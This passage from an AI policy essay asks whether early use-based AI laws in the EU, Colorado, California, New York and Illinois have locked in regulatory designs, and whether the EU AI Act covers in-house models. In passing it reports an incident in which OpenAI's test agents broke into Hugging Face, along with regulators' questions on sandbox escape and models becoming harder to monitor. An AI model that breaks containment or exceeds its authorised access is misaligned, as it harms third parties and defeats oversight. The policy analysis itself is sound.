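A proposal in Lawfare would delegate more. Every frontier developer would belong to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. A developer could appeal the organisation's decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. People who work with frontier models could probably update technical rules faster than officials, but they might write rules that suit their employers. The proposal relies on the organisation's governance and the agency's supervision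 to prevent this.

Legislators can also set dates for reviewing a rule. Winter and Bullock recommend this but admit that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would get more attention, but it could lapse during a political deadlock.

A better review would look for evidence that the measure has failed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that replacing each test that no longer works with a better one treats every failure as a separate technical problem, and that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own measures are getting worse. An agency using a compute threshold could test a random sample of models below it each year. If one in ten had a dangerous ability that the tests could detect, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one such model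 (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Finding one would show officials that the threshold was missing models it should cover, without waiting for an incident.

A statement of purpose can help judges when the law's wording no longer fits, although there is little evidence on how well such statements work. One probably wouldn't have helped with the home-recording law, because that law explicitly excluded computers.

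*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that legislators first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely watch how they do it. Officials would turn the principles into specific rules as they learned what worked. For the coding agent, a law might begin by requiring the developer to keep it within authorised limits. After a few years of inspections, regulators might require separate login details for each agent, logs that agents can't alter, and a maximum time for investigating an alert.

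This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it demands a lot of government. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, which is easy to accept for companies with large legal departments. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. That depends on having enough capable staff, and an agency without them might accept whatever the developer says is safe.

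Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks of frontier AI. It adds that over the past two years, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments. A better compute threshold wouldn't fix either problem.

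## Have early AI laws locked Europe and the American states into use-based rules?

A badly designed law does lasting damage only if legislators can't change it. Critics of present-harm regulation fear that governments that start with rules on hiring software or credit scoring will struggle to regulate frontier models later. The European Union, Colorado, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws, and three of the five have already rewritten theirs, which provides some evidence on whether the critics are right.

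### What lock-in would look like

Social scientists call it "path dependence" when an early choice makes some later choices much harder. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the layout outlasted the mechanical reasons for it because typists had learned it and offices bought machines to suit them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better. Their objection also applies to laws, since a rule may last for decades because it is a good one.

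If AI law were locked in, three signs should appear. The law would become harder to change as companies, officials and courts adapted to it. Groups that benefited from the old design, such as compliance consultants or the companies it exempted, would defend it. And legislators addressing a new danger would make new rules conform to the old framework, even when the fit was poor.

An invented example shows how the cost of switching laws could build up. Suppose a better law would be worth €100 million a year more than the existing one, and legislators look only five years ahead, so they count €500 million in benefits. Switching today would cost €200 million in retraining, new standards and paperwork, and each year the existing law is in force adds €150 million. After two years the cost reaches €500 million (200 + 2 × 150), and from then on legislators would see no gain in switching, although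 the better law would still be better. If they postpone the existing law's duties, the cost grows more slowly and they have longer to change their minds.

Legislators can also leave the old rules alone and add new ones beside them, which political scientists call layering. This is usually easier than replacement because nobody has to give up a rule they like. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, who study how institutions change, distinguish layering from conversion, in which officials turn an old rule to a new purpose, as California did when it used consumer law against OpenAI. One weakness of layering is that new rules can inherit definitions from the old ones that don't suit them.

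### How Europe came to regulate models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based much of it on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against safety requirements before selling it, and national authorities look for unsafe products on the market. The proposal applied the same approach to AI systems with certain listed uses and contained no separate duties for general-purpose models.

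National governments first considered leaving general-purpose systems mostly outside the law. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed to extend the law's original design to these systems. If someone might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems. But the provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the system's instructions.

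In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group known for studying AI's present harms, published a brief against leaving general-purpose AI out of the EU's AI law. More than 50 researchers and organisations signed it. They argued that the way developers build these systems creates risks, that the law should cover development as well as use, and that a standard legal disclaimer shouldn't release a developer from responsibility. This complicates the lock-in argument, because some of the people most concerned about present harms were pushing the EU away from a purely use-based law.

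In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the risk lay in how people used AI and not in the technology, and they asked for codes of conduct for the models instead of binding rules. France had a young developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments were defending the original use-based design and had an interest in keeping it, which is one of the signs of lock-in.

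They lost most of the argument. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with its own duties and threshold for systemic risk, enforced by the Commission. This was layering, since they kept the existing list of high-risk uses. The deal came 32 months after the proposal, but no company had yet had to comply with anything, so changing the design caused little disruption. We can learn little from the episode about how hard the change would have been after ten years of enforcement.

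### The newer rules started first

According to an EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website, most rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. Legislators agreed in 2026 to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. They didn't change the date for the rules on models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce on 2 August 2026.

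So the EU can enforce the chapter it added late at least 16 months before most of the duties it designed first. Preparations for the older duties are still at an early stage. For example, certain users of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was still asking for comments on the form for these assessments in November 2026.

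This order of events is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, in which use-based rules crowd out everything else. The delay also makes a later redesign easier, because fewer companies have built their procedures around the high-risk rules. But legislators kept the list of uses when they moved the dates, and the standards bodies and consultants who have been preparing for the rules will still want them to take effect.

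### Does the law reach a model nobody sells?

The strongest evidence for lock-in is in the chapter on models. Its duties apply once a company places a model "on the market", a phrase from product safety law. That trigger makes sense for a product like a toaster, which can't harm customers until the manufacturer supplies it, but much less sense for an AI agent that can break into another company's servers while it is still being tested.

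*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments over whether the law covers models that a company uses only in-house. Much of the dispute is about the law's wording. An AI system, meaning a model together with the software and tools that let it act, can come under the law when a company places it on the market or by "putting it into service". For a model, the law mentions only placing it on the market.

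| Provision | For covering in-house models | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing on the market | Supply for business use can be free, and Commission guidelines mention models "used for internal processes" | In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not put it on any market |
| Article 3(11), putting into service | Includes supply "for own use in the Union" | Applies to systems, not to models on their own |
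| Recital 97 | A model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service | Model duties don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights |
| Article 3(63), definition of a general-purpose model | Leaves out only research, development and prototyping that come before market placement | A model under test may not yet count as a general-purpose model at all |
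| Article 2(6), scientific research | Exempts only systems and models made and used solely for that purpose | A research model might qualify |
| Article 2(8), research and testing | The exemption ends when the company starts to use the system | Exempts testing before release or use |

Pistillo finds the argument based on recital 97 the most persuasive. Suppose an American developer gives a new model coding tools and lets its engineers in Dublin use it. The model and its tools make up an AI system, and the developer has put that system into service for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, the model counts as being on the market, so the duties for models apply. If the engineers were all in San Francisco, the developer would have a better defence, though the law also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

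It would be odd for the law to exclude these models. Pistillo points out that the law could then cover a company's in-house systems that run on narrow, less capable models but not those that run on general-purpose models, which are usually more dangerous.

The law is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident than to the Dublin example, because OpenAI was testing the agents and most of them ran on an unreleased research model. Even Pistillo, who reads the law broadly, thinks testing before internal use is arguably outside it. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model for other work, the Commission could argue that the company had put it into service before the test began.

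The Commission might also invoke the last sentence of Article 2(8), which denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions". The law defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI had planned no such trial, although the agents did reach the real world.

The AI Act doesn't define scientific research, so lawyers have little guidance on what counts. Pistillo draws an analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research must take place under controlled conditions and involve less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would probably be scientific research, while making a company's training chips run more efficiently would be product research. As Pistillo accepts,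 the analogy is imperfect because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

California's legislators wrote a separate law for frontier AI. It explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, so nobody has to settle that question of scope by comparison with a tonne of chemicals.

The problem is greatest for models that stay in-house permanently. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before its release. They must also describe how they have used the model, for instance to develop or test other models. These promises help with models headed for release, but a developer that never intends to release a model can argue that it has no such duties, even if that model is its most dangerous.

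Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is outside the law. But *The New York Times*, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), described the Hugging Face break-in as a murky case for enforcement because the law generally exempts testing before release.

### The AI Office asks anyway

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The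 Commission did not name the companies at the time.

By October the Commission had turned to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Euronews, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered outside evaluation and monitoring, as well as security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission sent more questions in November. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

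These questions cover the main things that went wrong in July, including how companies test models as well as what they sell. But a request for information doesn't settle whether the law applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose models in Europe, so the AI Office can ask about their safety practices without first proving that a particular research model was on the market. If the Commission tries to fine a company over a test, it will have to address whether the law applies to that test. The company could then appeal to the EU's courts, and a final ruling might take years.

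In an open letter that Uuk describes, a group of civil society organisations asked EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests, if necessary, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the means to check those declarations. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

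Legislators could remove the doubt about in-house models by adding a sentence to the law. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so the change would cost industry little, and the usual explanation for lock-in, large investments in the old design, doesn't apply. The political obstacle is probably bigger, because once the law is open for amendment, any group can try to change the parts it dislikes. Legislators were amending the law in the first half of 2026, before the break-in, and lawyers were still arguing about in-house models afterwards. If legislators amend it again without resolving the doubt, the evidence of lock-in will be much stronger.

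Layered laws can also leave gaps between agencies. ChatGPT now comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, argues that the EU needs both because the Digital Services Act suits risks from the service's design and use but doesn't regulate model training. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams share their risk assessments. Otherwise, one team could learn of a fault in the model from a service's users without the team responsible for the model finding out.

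### Colorado changes its mind

In May 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious use-based AI law of any American state. It would have required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026.

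They tried in spring 2025 and failed to agree. In a special session that August, they moved the starting date to the end of June 2026. In 2026 they repealed the law before its duties began and replaced it with a narrower one focused on transparency that is due to take effect in January 2027.

Colorado's experience is close to the opposite of lock-in. Businesses objected to the law's predicted cost and got it postponed and then weakened. Consumer and civil rights groups defended it without much success. People who see such laws as stepping stones expect campaigners to protect them, but Colorado's campaigners had no record of enforcement to cite because nobody had yet won a case or received an explanation under the law.

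Legislators started again but chose the same kind of trigger, so duties under the new law still depend on the type of decision that AI influences. That trigger suits the law's purpose of protecting people from unfair decisions. A critic could still see path dependence in the choice but, as with QWERTY, there is no lock-in unless something better was available. The stronger complaint is that legislators returned to this law repeatedly over two years and might have spent some of that time on frontier models, though there's no way to know whether they would have.

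### Where the frontier laws came from

California's frontier law, SB 53, grew out of an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, already had SB 53 before the legislature in 2025 as a smaller bill. That July he amended it to require more transparency from frontier companies and to strengthen whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

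Much of the rest came from the companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that many of the law's requirements codify practices that major developers already claimed to follow. The leading laboratories had been publishing their own safety frameworks since 2023, and SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers. Legislators therefore had a model to copy that was unrelated to rules on hiring software or deepfakes.

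Use-based thinking did affect the outcome once. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he complained that it ignored whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. France, Germany and Italy had raised the same objection to the EU's model rules a year earlier. The objection may have delayed a frontier law in California by a year. But SB 53 doesn't consider those factors either, and Newsom signed it, so the objection did not stop a weaker frontier law.

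California also had present-harm laws on AI by then, and they didn't prevent it from passing SB 53. The legislature placed SB 53 in the state's business code directly after a chapter on labelling AI-generated content. Center Forward (2026), an American non-profit, notes that Newsom signed another labelling measure in October 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act was tougher when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The governor signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and by March 2026 they had brought it closely into line with California's law. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. Illinois followed that summer. Its law closely mirrors the other two, as Davis Wright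 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but adds yearly outside audits.

All three states reused some existing agencies and laws, though little of this came from laws on AI's present harms. In California, developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general, who already enforces consumer law, enforces the AI law too. Illinois relies on its whistleblower laws to protect employees who report safety risks, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

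New York's choice is the most interesting for the stepping-stone claim, because the state gave oversight of frontier AI to its Department of Financial Services. The department has long protected the customers of banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required those companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Frontier developers in New York will have the same deadline. The state reused an existing agency and perhaps its ways of working, but it apparently did not copy the deadline from the agency's rules. The 72-hour deadline was already in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, before the state chose the department to oversee the law.

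### Lock-in, layering or independence?

| Law | Best description | Evidence for that | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Weak lock-in at most | The list of uses survived the 2026 amendments | Legislators postponed the duties, and newer rules overtook them |
| EU rules on models | Layering, with an inherited trigger | A separate chapter that still depends on market placement | The AI Office is already asking about tests |
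| Colorado | No lock-in | Legislators delayed, repealed and replaced the law | The replacement still depends on use |
| California | Mostly independent | Text from an earlier frontier bill and company practice | The attorney general enforces both kinds of law |
| New York | Independent text, existing agency | California's wording, overseen by the financial regulator | That agency's experience is with banks, not AI models |
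| Illinois | Independent of the state's present-harm laws | Closely follows California and New York | Relies on general whistleblower law |

The critics are partly right about Europe. The EU was able to regulate models despite its use-based rules, but it carried over an assumption from product safety that danger begins when a company supplies something to others. This isn't quite the problem critics usually describe, because an EU law that never mentioned hiring or credit scoring could have contained the same assumption if its drafters had started from the same product rules.

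The American evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the three state laws are closer to one case than to three. Legislators in New York and Illinois could follow the text California had already passed, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says the laws appear to be an intentionally coordinated set, with shared definitions and core duties. It is too early to see the effects of long enforcement, since California's law began to apply only in January 2026 and the other two start in 2027.

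If lock-in develops in the American states, it may be in these frontier laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. Each state that adopts the common text makes it harder for other states to depart from that text, because developers would have to meet two standards. The largest developers have already built their procedures around such frameworks, so they have a reason to defend the design. Legislators drafting new bills are also starting from this design, as those in Illinois did when they added an audit requirement.

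The common text lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. Martino Lena sees a similar weakness in Europe, where the AI Office has to enforce the law using ideas of safety that the companies partly define themselves, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A state that wanted to set its own limit would have to depart from the common text, and the federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI at all. If Congress adopted the common text and barred states from going further, only Congress could correct it.
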